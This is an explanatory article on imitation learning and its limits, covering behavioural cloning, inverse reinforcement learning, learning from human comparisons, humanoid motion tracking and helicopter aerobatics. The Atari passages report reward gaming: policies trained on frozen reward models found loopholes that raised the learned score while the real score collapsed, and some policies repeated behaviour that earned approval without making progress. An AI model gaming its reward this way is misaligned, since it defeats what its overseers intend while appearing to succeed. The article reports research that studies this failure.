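# The limits of learning from demonstrations: tasks that cannot be shown and tasks that would take too many examples

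## What learning from demonstrations assumes

Learning from demonstrations, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples instead of explicit instructions. Each example is a demonstration, and the person or system that produces it is the demonstrator. A demonstration may be the path of a robot arm steered by remote control, the record of a game of Go, or a person's written answer to a question. Training on demonstrations produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. Today the policy is usually a neural network.

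Learning from demonstrations appeals to engineers because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. Parr (2024) illustrates this in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* by asking students what they are optimizing when they ride a bicycle.

There are two main ways to use demonstrations. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a goal that would explain those actions, and a policy is then trained to pursue that goal. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), describes the difference as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way. Both methods need somebody to show the behaviour, or something close to it, which is impractical or impossible for many tasks.

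### Behavioural cloning

Cloning turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning, the technique that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. The demonstrations supply pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The policy π gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the policy until the demonstrated actions become probable. For n recorded pairs, the usual loss (the number that training makes as small as possible) is

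L(π) = −(1/n) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

that is, minus the log probability of the demonstrated action, averaged over the data. A pair to which the policy gives probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the sum, and a pair to which it gives 0.1 contributes about 2.3, so the largest penalties fall where policy and demonstrator disagree most. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, write the same objective with the sign reversed, as a log probability to maximise, for the commands of a robot arm.

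This simple method has worked on real machines. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a project in which researchers mounted cameras on a hiker, labelled each image of the forest trail with the direction the hiker walked, and trained a network to predict the direction from the image. The network then steered a small drone down the trail. Another network learned steering commands from a human driver and drove a car in traffic on local roads using a single front-facing camera. Developers of chat assistants also use cloning, which they call supervised fine-tuning. They start with a pretrained language model and train it on demonstrations in the form of written answers.

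The loss measures agreement with the demonstrator, not how well the task went, so a clumsy demonstration is as good a target as a graceful one. For this reason, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis caution that designers do not generally intend an imitator to outperform its expert, although some methods add another mechanism to imitation with that aim. If there are no demonstrations, the loss is a sum with no terms, so every policy fits the data equally well and training has no target.

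### Rewards, and how to infer them

IRL builds on reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Sometimes a program can supply the reward. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which Zhang and colleagues use as a running example, the reward is the score that the game engine reports. Such a reward is checkable, as are the result of a Go game, an answer that matches the known solution, and a formal proof that a proof checker accepts. Where no program can judge the behaviour, people may still be able to make comparisons by judging which of two outputs or clips is better. Developers can then fit a reward model, a network that scores behaviour, to those judgements. Zhang and colleagues compare this kind of guidance to sports coaching, where the coach typically cannot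 perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback.

Learning from demonstrations reverses the problem, since the behaviour is given and the reward is unknown. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) define the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They hoped to use such rewards to build capable agents and to model how people and animals learn. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argued that a reward is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. For example, "get the parcel to the shelf quickly" is shorter than a table of joint angles and still applies if the shelf is moved.

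Most IRL algorithms work in rounds. They start with an arbitrary policy, run it, and compare its behaviour with the demonstrations. They then use the comparison to estimate a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores best, train a new policy on that reward with RL, and repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrator. Training the policies takes most of the computation, because each round contains a complete RL problem.

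Early methods required the demonstrator's behaviour to beat every alternative by a clear margin. Real demonstrations are too noisy for that, so later work turned to probabilities. The usual model, which goes back in this form to Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concerns whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of situations and actions. It makes the probability of a trajectory ξ proportional to the exponential of its reward:

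P(ξ) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′))

The constant β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally probable, and as β grows the probability of the best one approaches 1. At β = 1, a trajectory that is one unit of reward better than another is about 2.7 times as probable. The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the demonstrator could have chosen, and the designer must decide which trajectories those are.

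*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) explains that many IRL algorithms fit the reward by minimising the same averaged loss as cloning. Cloning adjusts the policy directly, while IRL adjusts the reward and computes the policy that a demonstrator with that reward would follow. Like cloning, IRL has no data to fit if there are no demonstrations, so the designer's prior assumptions alone determine its estimate of the reward.

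### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even plentiful and perfect demonstrations do not determine what the demonstrator wants. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one, so it is always a solution. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue in all of their algorithms. As a rule of thumb, they preferred a reward that fits the demonstrations and separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

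When the demonstrator shows clear preferences, the probabilistic model excludes the zero reward, which predicts random choices, but it leaves many other rewards possible. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that expert behaviour alone identifies a reward only up to a term that depends on the situation. In effect, one can add a bonus to any situation and take it back when the system leaves without changing the best behaviour.

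This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same, because the same actions are best there under every reward in the family, but it matters when the environment changes. If a courier always leaves a building by the east door, the goal may be to reach the street or to pass through that particular door. An observer could tell which only by watching the courier in a building with a different layout. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a formal version of this idea, in which demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics (the rules by which actions change the situation) can resolve the ambiguity. This approach requires more demonstrations, from an expert who can perform the task in both environments.

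### The demonstrator that both methods need

The most basic assumption is that the demonstrator can perform the task. Song and colleagues observe that robotics papers rarely state this assumption, and that benchmark tasks tend to be variations on picking things up and putting them down, partly because such demonstrations are easy to collect. Success rates on those benchmarks therefore leave out tasks that people cannot demonstrate. The team tested three such tasks. A two-armed robot had to lift a plate of eight small tomatoes onto a raised surface, pass a marker from one gripper to the other and stand it upright, or pour wine into a glass held by a many-jointed robot hand. Operators using virtual-reality controllers succeeded at most once in ten attempts at each task.

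The operators could still say what went wrong, for instance that the plate tilted too far. The team had a coding agent write guardrails, short programs that limit the operator's commands before they reach the robot, and revise them after each session. Operators then succeeded in 70% to 90% of their attempts to collect demonstrations, and policies cloned from the data succeeded in 60% to 70% of trials with the guardrails still in place. The task had seemed impossible partly because of a problem with the controls.

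The demonstrator should also perform the task nearly as well as possible, not merely complete it. In simulations by Sun, Zhu and Howard (*Training Humans to Teach Robots*, 2026), every demonstration completed the task, but variation in path, timing or the angle of contact lowered the trained robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. The team also found that people can learn to demonstrate well. Novices they had trained still taught robots better two months later, on new tasks and without a refresher.

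Sometimes a competent demonstrator gives a poor demonstration because of the equipment. A joystick that controls only some of a robot arm's axes at a time forces the operator to move in separate segments, even though the arm could move smoothly along all its axes at once. Cloning copies these segmented movements. IRL can also learn them if its reward scores actions, because they are the actions the expert took. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) avoided this by rewarding only progress. They scored each recorded situation by how soon the demonstration reached its goal from there, extended the scores to new situations the robot encountered, and used RL to find a route that didn't have to follow the demonstration. On a pick-and-place task, a real arm took 100 seconds with imitation and 12 seconds with this method. The method requires the demonstrator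 to reach the right end state, however awkwardly, so it suits tasks defined by reaching an end state.

Demonstrators also need not be nearly perfect if the algorithm knows a limit on how far each one falls short of the best behaviour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take several flawed demonstrators, find all the rewards compatible with each one's stated limit, and keep only the rewards compatible with every limit. They prove that this can recover the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task. The proof assumes that the stated limits are true. If a demonstrator is worse than its stated limit, the algorithm may discard the correct reward.

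Learning from demonstrations also assumes that the demonstrations cover the situations the policy will later face. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. It leaves the policy without guidance, and errors can compound over a long task. IRL offers some protection because the policy practises under the inferred reward and learns from the results of its own mistakes. But the inferred reward is itself an extrapolation in situations the demonstrations don't include.

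Finally, the learner must be able to match the demonstrator's actions and observations to its own. The hiker on the forest trail could not fly, but this did not matter because "left", "right" and "straight on" apply equally to a walker and a drone. A video of a person folding a shirt shows how the cloth moves but contains no motor commands for a robot with two fingers, so the robot has to work out which commands would produce the same movement. Observations can also fail to match. If a driver brakes on hearing a siren and the policy receives only camera images, the data contain braking for no visible reason.

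### Learning from failed attempts

A demonstrator who cannot perform a task may still reveal its goal by trying. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may therefore be able to learn from failed attempts, whereas plain cloning usually reproduces the failure. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) describes a method that Grollman and Billard published in 2011 for learning from people who attempt a movement and never manage it. Somebody has to label the attempts as failures and sort them by hand into those that overshoot the target and those that fall short, with the target lying between the two groups.

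*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) presents an algorithm that learns from both failed and successful attempts. It looks for a reward whose best policy resembles the successes and differs from the failures, as measured by features such as the distance to an obstacle. On navigation tasks, including one with data from a real telepresence robot, it did better than the standard method, most clearly when successes were scarce. Failures help because they rule out rewards that successes alone would permit. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, using misjudged pairs of answers as the failed attempts.

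A failed attempt is still harder to interpret than a successful one, because it does not show which part was wrong. Most of the movement may have been right. Song and colleagues found support for this in cloning, where policies trained on successful and partly failed attempts together did better than policies trained on the successes alone. The mixed dataset was also larger, so some of the gain may have come from its size.

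### A parcel that the operator could not throw

To interpret a demonstration correctly, a learner needs an assumption about what else the demonstrator could have done. Suppose a robot arm has to move a parcel across a room. The arm can throw the parcel, which takes 10 seconds. Its operator, using a slow remote control, can only carry it, which takes 30 seconds, or push it along the floor, which takes 50, and chooses to carry it.

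Cloning produces an arm that carries parcels in 30 seconds. IRL has to weigh possible goals against each other. Let the reward fall by one unit for every ten seconds, so that throwing earns −1, carrying −3 and pushing −5, and set β to 1. Consider also a goal under which throwing is objectionable, perhaps because the parcel is fragile, and earns −5 like pushing, and a goal under which all three options earn the same. The exponential model then gives these probabilities that the operator carries the parcel:

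| Goal | Best option for the arm | If the operator could carry or push | If the operator could also throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster is better | Throw | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Faster is better, but throwing is objectionable | Carry | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Speed does not matter | Any | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An algorithm with the correct list of options, carrying and pushing, infers that the operator prefers speed. After ten carried parcels, that preference is nearly 300 times as well supported as indifference. If the algorithm's reward depends on time alone, it will recommend throwing, which the operator could not have shown. An algorithm that wrongly includes throwing among the operator's options infers from the same ten parcels that the operator dislikes throwing, because an operator in a hurry would have thrown them. The odds for that explanation over a simple preference for speed are more than 100 million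 to one, and further demonstrations increase them. The same data therefore lead to opposite conclusions about throwing, depending on what the algorithm assumes the demonstrator could do.

Even the correct list does not guarantee a good recommendation. The two goals that favour speed both have probability 0.88 in that list's column, so the data cannot show whether throwing would be welcome. If the parcel holds glassware, no number of demonstrations from this operator will reveal that throwing it is a mistake.

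The parcel is a simplified form of a case that Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) analyse in *I Know What You Meant*. A user with limited control of an assistive robot arm tries to carry a cup of coffee upright and, at best, spills three quarters of it. An algorithm that assumes the user could have produced any trajectory concludes that the user wants to spill coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that overestimating a person's abilities can make the algorithm certain of the wrong reward, while underestimating them can at worst teach it nothing. They recommend erring on the low side, by comparing each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements. A designer cannot wait for users to reveal their limits, because people trying to teach a robot rarely show it the worst they can do. In an example with two possible movements and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations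 is at most 29%.

It is less certain how often such errors do damage. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) gave algorithms randomly chosen wrong lists of options in small simulated grid worlds. The median loss of reward was zero for every kind of error they tried, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did, but the worst cases pushed the inferred reward towards the opposite of the true one. A realistic error was enough to make the algorithm infer a badly wrong reward. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, but the algorithm assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that stayed clear of the lava.

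Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that a tiny error in the model of the demonstrator can produce a very large error in the reward, but the proof relies on an error tailored to the exact actions in the dataset. Under milder conditions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, and their experiments with simulated and human data support this. These results are reassuring about small errors, but the error in the parcel example is large. For an operator who values speed, the wrong list of options changes the probability of carrying from 0.88 to 0.12.

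### Where demonstrations run out

Some tasks have no usable demonstrator. A person who can recognise a good backflip may lack the body or the skill to perform one, and a person with the skill may be unable to apply it through a machine's controls. Helicopter pilots can come close to a difficult manoeuvre without ever flying it cleanly. The most instructive driving situations include near-collisions, which a careful driver should not create to collect data. Nobody can demonstrate a Go move or a mathematical proof beyond anything that people have produced.

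People can do other tasks well, but demonstrating them takes too much work. A single example may take too long, as when someone has to read an entire book before summarising it. Or each example may take a reasonable amount of work, but the task needs too many of them. A household robot, for example, has to deal with different rooms and objects in every home, and users can ask a chat assistant for almost anything.

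## A simulated robot's backflip: behaviour people can recognise but not perform

In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without showing it a backflip or writing a formula to score one. The team wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human body (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). The backflipping robot, called the Hopper, is a small example, a chain of four segments with a motor at each of its three joints. A person cannot act out its movements, and steering it through a flip would mean choosing three motor commands many times a second.

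The team saw no clear way to write a program that would reward a backflip. A person could score the robot's attempts, but RL may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score. The team therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of the practice and trained a reward model to judge the rest.

### The training loop

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy moves the simulated robot, and an RL algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward from the current reward model. In the second, a program cuts clips from recordings of the robot and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. In the third, supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far, and the policy continues training with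 the updated model.

The clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds. The team would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result with single frames. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but took longer to judge. Very short clips saved little time because people first had to work out what was happening. Contractors typically took 3 to 5 seconds to answer. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore anything outside the clip.

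The standard versions of these simulated tasks end an attempt when the robot falls over, which gives the policy some information about the goal. Christiano and colleagues let attempts continue after a fall, so that the comparisons were the only guidance about what to do.

### From comparisons to a reward

The reward model r gives a number to each moment of a clip. The probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends on the sums of these numbers:

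P(A preferred) = exp(Σ r over A) / (exp(Σ r over A) + exp(Σ r over B))

If A's rewards add up to 3 and B's to 1, the model predicts a probability of 0.88 that the person will choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices more probable, using the same kind of loss as cloning. Choosing A adds only 0.13 to the loss, while choosing B adds 2.13, and training then raises B's total reward relative to A's.

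People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The team therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the prediction in the example to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84. No answer then has a probability below 0.05, so one mistake can add at most 3.0 to the loss. Without this assumption, a mistake on two clips whose sums differ by 10 would add about 10, and a few such mistakes could distort the reward.

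Christiano and colleagues liken the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. The formula also depends only on differences, so adding the same amount to the reward at every moment changes no prediction. The comparisons therefore do not determine where zero should be, and the team shifted the rewards to an average of zero.

The formula is also the exponential model from inverse reinforcement learning, with β = 1 and only two trajectories in the denominator. In the parcel example, the algorithm had to guess what else the operator could have done. In a comparison it doesn't have to guess, because both options are on the screen. An operator who has no way of throwing a parcel can still prefer a clip in which the arm throws it.

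### What the robots learned

The Hopper learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. It flipped backwards, landed upright and repeated the movement consistently. Another simulated robot, the Half-Cheetah, learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In the Atari racing game Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to keep level with other cars for much of the time instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background disrupted it.

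No score exists for these behaviours, so the team also ran standard tasks that have a score, the true reward, and hid it from the policy. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as those trained by RL on the true reward. The team also replaced the people with a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 of its answers, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded movements that usually lead to reward. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, policies trained on human answers did clearly better than those trained on the program's, apparently because the instructions asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

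Results on seven Atari games were weaker. With 5,500 human comparisons, the policies improved substantially on most games but often fell short of RL with the real score. In Q*bert the policy never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, however, learning from comparisons beat RL with the real score. Random play rarely overtakes a car, so ordinary RL had little reward to learn from, while people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

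The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Developers later used the same kind of reward model to train chat assistants.

The authors trained no policy on demonstrations, so the study does not show whether comparisons work better. They assumed, but did not test, that the new behaviours are hard to demonstrate. They made the comparisons for the backflip and the other new behaviours themselves, judged the results from videos, and reported no success rate. The evidence from outside contractors comes from the standard tasks, with one training run for each.

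### Why people had to keep comparing

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

This probably happens because an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the reward model learns from early clips that missing the ball is bad but learns little about scoring. Once the policy can return every ball, it reaches situations that those clips never covered. This is another case of distribution shift, this time in the reward model. If people keep comparing clips during training, they see the endless volleys and can prefer clips in which the policy scores.

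A reward model can fail in this way even after thorough training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new policies from scratch. In three of nine games, the new policies found loopholes that raised the reward model's score while the real game score collapsed. The team found no lasting exploitation of this kind when comparisons continued throughout training.

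### Games that need a demonstration

People comparing clips can only choose between behaviours that the policy has already produced. The Hopper's early tumbling probably included some clips with slightly more backward rotation than others, so people could prefer those from the start. Montezuma's Revenge is harder to teach this way, because a player has to make a long series of correct moves before anything good happens. If no clip shows progress, people cannot reward it.

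Ibarz and colleagues tested this by combining demonstrations with comparisons. They trained a policy to imitate recordings of a human player, collected comparisons between clips of its play, and improved it by RL on a reward model trained on those comparisons. They evaluated this method against imitation alone and comparisons alone, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In most runs a program judged the clips by the game score, but in some human contractors judged them instead.

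Policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, two games that require long exploration. Demonstrations got the policy started and typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually one recorded game, was enough for a significant improvement.

Imitation alone also performed poorly. About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the combined method to beat it in seven of the nine games. The combined method played better than humans in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the recorded player was relatively poor.

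Most of these figures probably overstate how well learning from comparisons works, because the answers came from a program with access to the score. Training on human answers worked about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Contractors tended to prefer clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, so some policies got stuck repeating behaviour that earned approval but made no progress.

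### A real arm that people struggled to steer

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combined the same two kinds of guidance on a physical robot. Its method, DemPref, treats the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as the gripper's distance from a goal and from an obstacle. A demonstration makes some sets of weights more probable than others. The algorithm then generates pairs of trajectories for the person to compare, each chosen so that either answer will rule out many of the remaining sets of weights.

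Fifteen people used DemPref and ordinary IRL to train a Fetch robot. The task was to bring the robot's gripper as close as possible to a goal while keeping it low and avoiding a block. For IRL, each person used a keyboard to steer the seven-jointed arm through five demonstrations. For DemPref, each person gave one demonstration and made 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because a simulated user reached similar accuracy with both. They also varied which method people tried first. They then trained a policy on each inferred reward and showed participants the results on the real arm, with the block and goal in new positions.

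Participants rated the DemPref robot as better at the task and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled with the controls. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the study describes a user who was very experienced at controlling robots but whose demonstration was choppy and missed the goal. Many of the robots trained by IRL did not try to reach the goal. In several cases the inferred reward put too much weight on avoiding the block, so the arm stayed away when the block was closer than in training.

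Palan and colleagues expected better features and more varied training layouts to fix this. Some of DemPref's advantage may therefore be due as much to the narrow training set as to the poor steering. Participants also did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. The algorithm took about 45 seconds to generate each pair, or 11 minutes of waiting in total, and one participant said IRL had taken less time overall.

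DemPref began with a demonstration, so its results do not show that comparisons can replace demonstrations. In simulations without a demonstration, the algorithm needed 20 to 35 comparisons to match its performance with one demonstration and ten comparisons. But on the simulated Fetch arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one.

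Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, proved that an algorithm gains the most information by collecting demonstrations first, because it can then aim its comparison questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear. The benefit of this order was small but consistent in their simulations. Their algorithm also favours informative questions that the person is likely to be able to answer. Few people can tell a car merging at 24.9 miles per hour from one merging at 25.1, even though asking which is better would divide the possibilities neatly. In studies with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 people on the Fetch arm, participants found the algorithm's questions easier.

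Better ways of demonstrating can also help. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a method in which a person guides a robot arm through the task by hand, then pushes it back on course when it makes a mistake. The person can also compare examples of the robot's behaviour to settle whatever is still unclear. Guiding by hand avoids the keyboard, but it works only if the robot is within reach and moving slowly enough to hold, so nobody could use it to demonstrate a backflip.

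### Human bodies and robot bodies

A keyboard is a poor way to demonstrate because the operator's finger movements have little in common with the robot arm's. Researchers call the general difficulty the correspondence problem. *DIRIGENt* (2025), citing Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), describes it as the challenge of mapping between a human body and a robotic one. *Hand2Robot* (2026) divides it into translating human actions into robot actions, turning a person's view of the scene into observations the robot can use, and coping with the differences between their bodies.

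The mapping is much easier for a humanoid robot, because its knees, hips and shoulders correspond to a person's. Engineers start with motion capture, which records how a performer's body moves. A program then retargets the recording, meaning it converts each human pose into a similar robot pose. The method in *Retargeting Matters* (2025) searches for the robot's pose one frame at a time, starting from the pose it found for the previous frame.

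The result is a sequence of poses without motor commands, so RL has to find the commands. A policy is trained in simulation with a reward for staying close to the retargeted motion. *RoSHI* (2026) uses a typical reward, which compares joint angles and speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, the position and orientation of the body, and contacts with the ground. The trained policy then runs on the real robot.

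This approach rewards the policy for staying close to the demonstration, so it needs neither comparisons nor IRL. But the policy may copy things that don't suit the robot's body. In tests of fast movements for *RoSHI*, the robot often moved faster than the person had, probably because its reward required it to cover the same distance as well as reproduce the gait.

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) used motion tracking to teach a real humanoid cartwheels, jumping spins and sprinting. *OmniRetarget* (2025) includes a parkour backflip off a wall, based on a clip from a commercial animation library. The policy succeeded in all five attempts on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, but this is a small sample of one move. *OmniXtreme* (2026) presents a single policy that performs flips, breakdance and martial-arts moves on a physical robot, although its evidence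 for these moves is recorded performances.

Tracking works better for some movements than others. *Retargeting Matters* tested 21 human motions with several retargeting methods. For 14 of them, including running, hopping and kung fu, policies succeeded in more than 98% of simulated trials with every method. For the other seven, success varied widely with the method.

### Motions that a robot cannot reproduce

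Even a robot with human proportions cannot follow every human movement, and retargeting introduces further errors. *RoboMoCap* (2026) retargeted about 18 hours of human motion to the G1 and checked the results for problems such as feet sinking into the floor and limbs passing through each other. Only 7.4% of clips passed with the frame-by-frame method from *Retargeting Matters*. With *OmniRetarget*'s method 53.6% passed, and with an older one 79.6%, though *OmniRetarget* followed the human movement more closely. These pass rates describe the motions the robot is supposed to track. They don't predict how often it would fall, because the simulator's physics prevents a policy from following a reference through the floor.

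Flawed references still make learning harder, and adding more of them can worsen the results. *OmniTrack* (2026) trained policies on different amounts of the same motion-capture collection. Learning deteriorated significantly as the dataset of raw retargeted motions grew, but training remained stable when the team first made the motions physically consistent.

Other teams remove the worst recordings before training. The filter in *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) rejects motions that are very jerky, that put the centre of mass far outside the feet's support, or in which the feet float above the ground or sink into it. *LIMMT* (2026) first discards motions that a rigid humanoid cannot perform in a simulator, then selects a varied set from the rest. The order matters because broken motions look unusual, so a search for variety would tend to pick them. Such filters need careful settings if the robot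 is to learn acrobatics, since a person doing a backflip also has both feet off the ground.

Researchers can help people give better demonstrations instead of discarding bad ones afterwards. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026), people demonstrated tasks for a robot arm by moving a hand-held gripper. One learned model estimated the command that would make the arm follow each movement, and another predicted where that command would take the arm. A large gap between the prediction and the recording meant that the arm could not follow the movement. The handle then vibrated, and a screen marked the problem in colour after the attempt.

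Policies cloned from demonstrations given with both kinds of warning inserted a peg in 90% of trials and traced a circle in 88%. Policies cloned from demonstrations without warnings succeeded in 0% and 26.7%. All 15 participants gave the demonstrations without warnings first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The method also left out infeasible data during training, which helped mainly when demonstrations were scarce. On the peg task, this raised success from 32% to 76% with half the demonstrations, but only from 88% to 90% with all of them.

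A robot's own practice can also reveal which demonstrations suit it. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, trained a network to reconstruct movements that the robot had already made. If the network reconstructed a human movement badly, that movement counted for little in training. As the robot gained experience, it could use more of the demonstrations. Trained this way, a real four-legged robot with a gripper walked to an object and picked it up in 70% to 80% of trials, compared with 10% to 30% for two methods that lacked the check. The team deliberately included movements that would be difficult for the robot, so the gap may be smaller with more cautious demonstrators.

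A person could teach that four-legged robot by hand because the task depended mainly on where the gripper went, and a hand can trace the same path. A flip involves the whole body. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) shows that even a robot bicycle, with its very different shape, can learn a flip by tracking a reference motion, but the reference has to fit the machine. Policies that imitated only the initial reference succeeded in 49% of simulated attempts, and repeated rounds of imitation raised this to 93%. The physical robot then performed front flips.

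Whether a person can demonstrate a backflip to a robot therefore depends largely on the robot's body. A G1 can copy much of what a gymnast does with arms, hips and knees. The Hopper has one leg and no arms, so it could learn little more from a recording of the gymnast than how high to jump and how fast to turn.

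## Helicopter aerobatics: manoeuvres that pilots fly imperfectly

A skilled pilot can make a radio-controlled helicopter flip end over end, but it drifts when it should stay in place, and no two attempts are the same. A group from Stanford University used these flawed attempts to teach model helicopters aerobatics, and the helicopters flew better than the pilot had in his demonstrations. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) introduced the method, and *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) extended it to harder manoeuvres.

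The demonstrations were flawed because the manoeuvres are very hard to fly exactly, not because the pilot lacked skill. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* describes the pilot, Garett Oku, as able to fly aerobatics with helicopters he had never seen before.

The manoeuvres are also hard to write down. A computer needs a target trajectory that gives the helicopter's position, orientation and speed at every moment, and the helicopter must be physically able to fly it. When the group had earlier written such targets by hand, the helicopter flew flips and rolls only to a novice's standard. The tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, failed every time.

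### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Suppose a pilot tries five times to fly through a point 10 metres above the ground, and the helicopter passes at 12, 9, 11, 7 and 11 metres. The errors cancel out, so the average height is exactly 10 metres, although no flight passed through the intended point.

Errors cancel exactly only by luck, but the average of several flights tends to be more accurate than a single flight. The typical (root-mean-square) error of these five flights is 1.8 metres. If errors are independent, the average of n flights typically misses by 1.8/√n metres, which is 0.8 metres for five flights and 0.4 metres for twenty.

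Now suppose the pilot also misjudges height from the ground and flies 2 metres too high every time. The heights become 14, 11, 13, 9 and 13 metres, which average 12. Averaging more flights would not remove the 2-metre error.

Correcting a shared error takes information from outside the flights. If an expert says that the point should be at 10 metres, give or take 0.4, a program can weight each source by its precision, meaning one divided by the square of its typical error:

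(12/0.8² + 10/0.4²) / (1/0.8² + 1/0.4²) = 10.4 metres

The estimate is closer to the expert's figure than to the average of five flights because the program treats the expert's figure as more precise. If the expert is wrong, the advice makes the estimate worse.

Averaging also depends on every flight being an attempt at the same path. Welte and Rayyes (2025) warn in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* that averaging several valid ways of grasping an object often produces an unnatural or ineffective movement. Similarly, if two pilots pass a tree on opposite sides, the average of their paths can go through the tree.

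### Recovering the intended flight

Averaging recordings of a whole manoeuvre second by second fails, even when the pilot intends the same manoeuvre each time. Three seconds into a flip, the helicopter may be upside down in one recording and still tipping over in another, so the average mixes different stages of the flip. It may also be a path that no helicopter could fly.

Coates and colleagues therefore treat each flight as a noisy, time-warped recording of one hidden trajectory, the flight that the pilot intended. Leaving out some details, the j-th moment of a recording is

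yⱼ = z at time τ(j) + drift + noise

Here z is the intended trajectory, and τ(j) is the stage the helicopter had reached in it at that moment. The program divides the intended trajectory into about twice as many time steps as an average recording has. Each step of a recording then moves one, two or three steps along the trajectory, which allows for a pilot who flies some parts faster than others.

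A second equation links each moment of the intended trajectory to the next through a rough model of the helicopter's physics. The team fitted this model to 20 minutes of flight data and added a correction for each stage of the manoeuvre, learned from prediction errors that recur across the flights. The equation pushes the estimate towards trajectories that the helicopter can fly.

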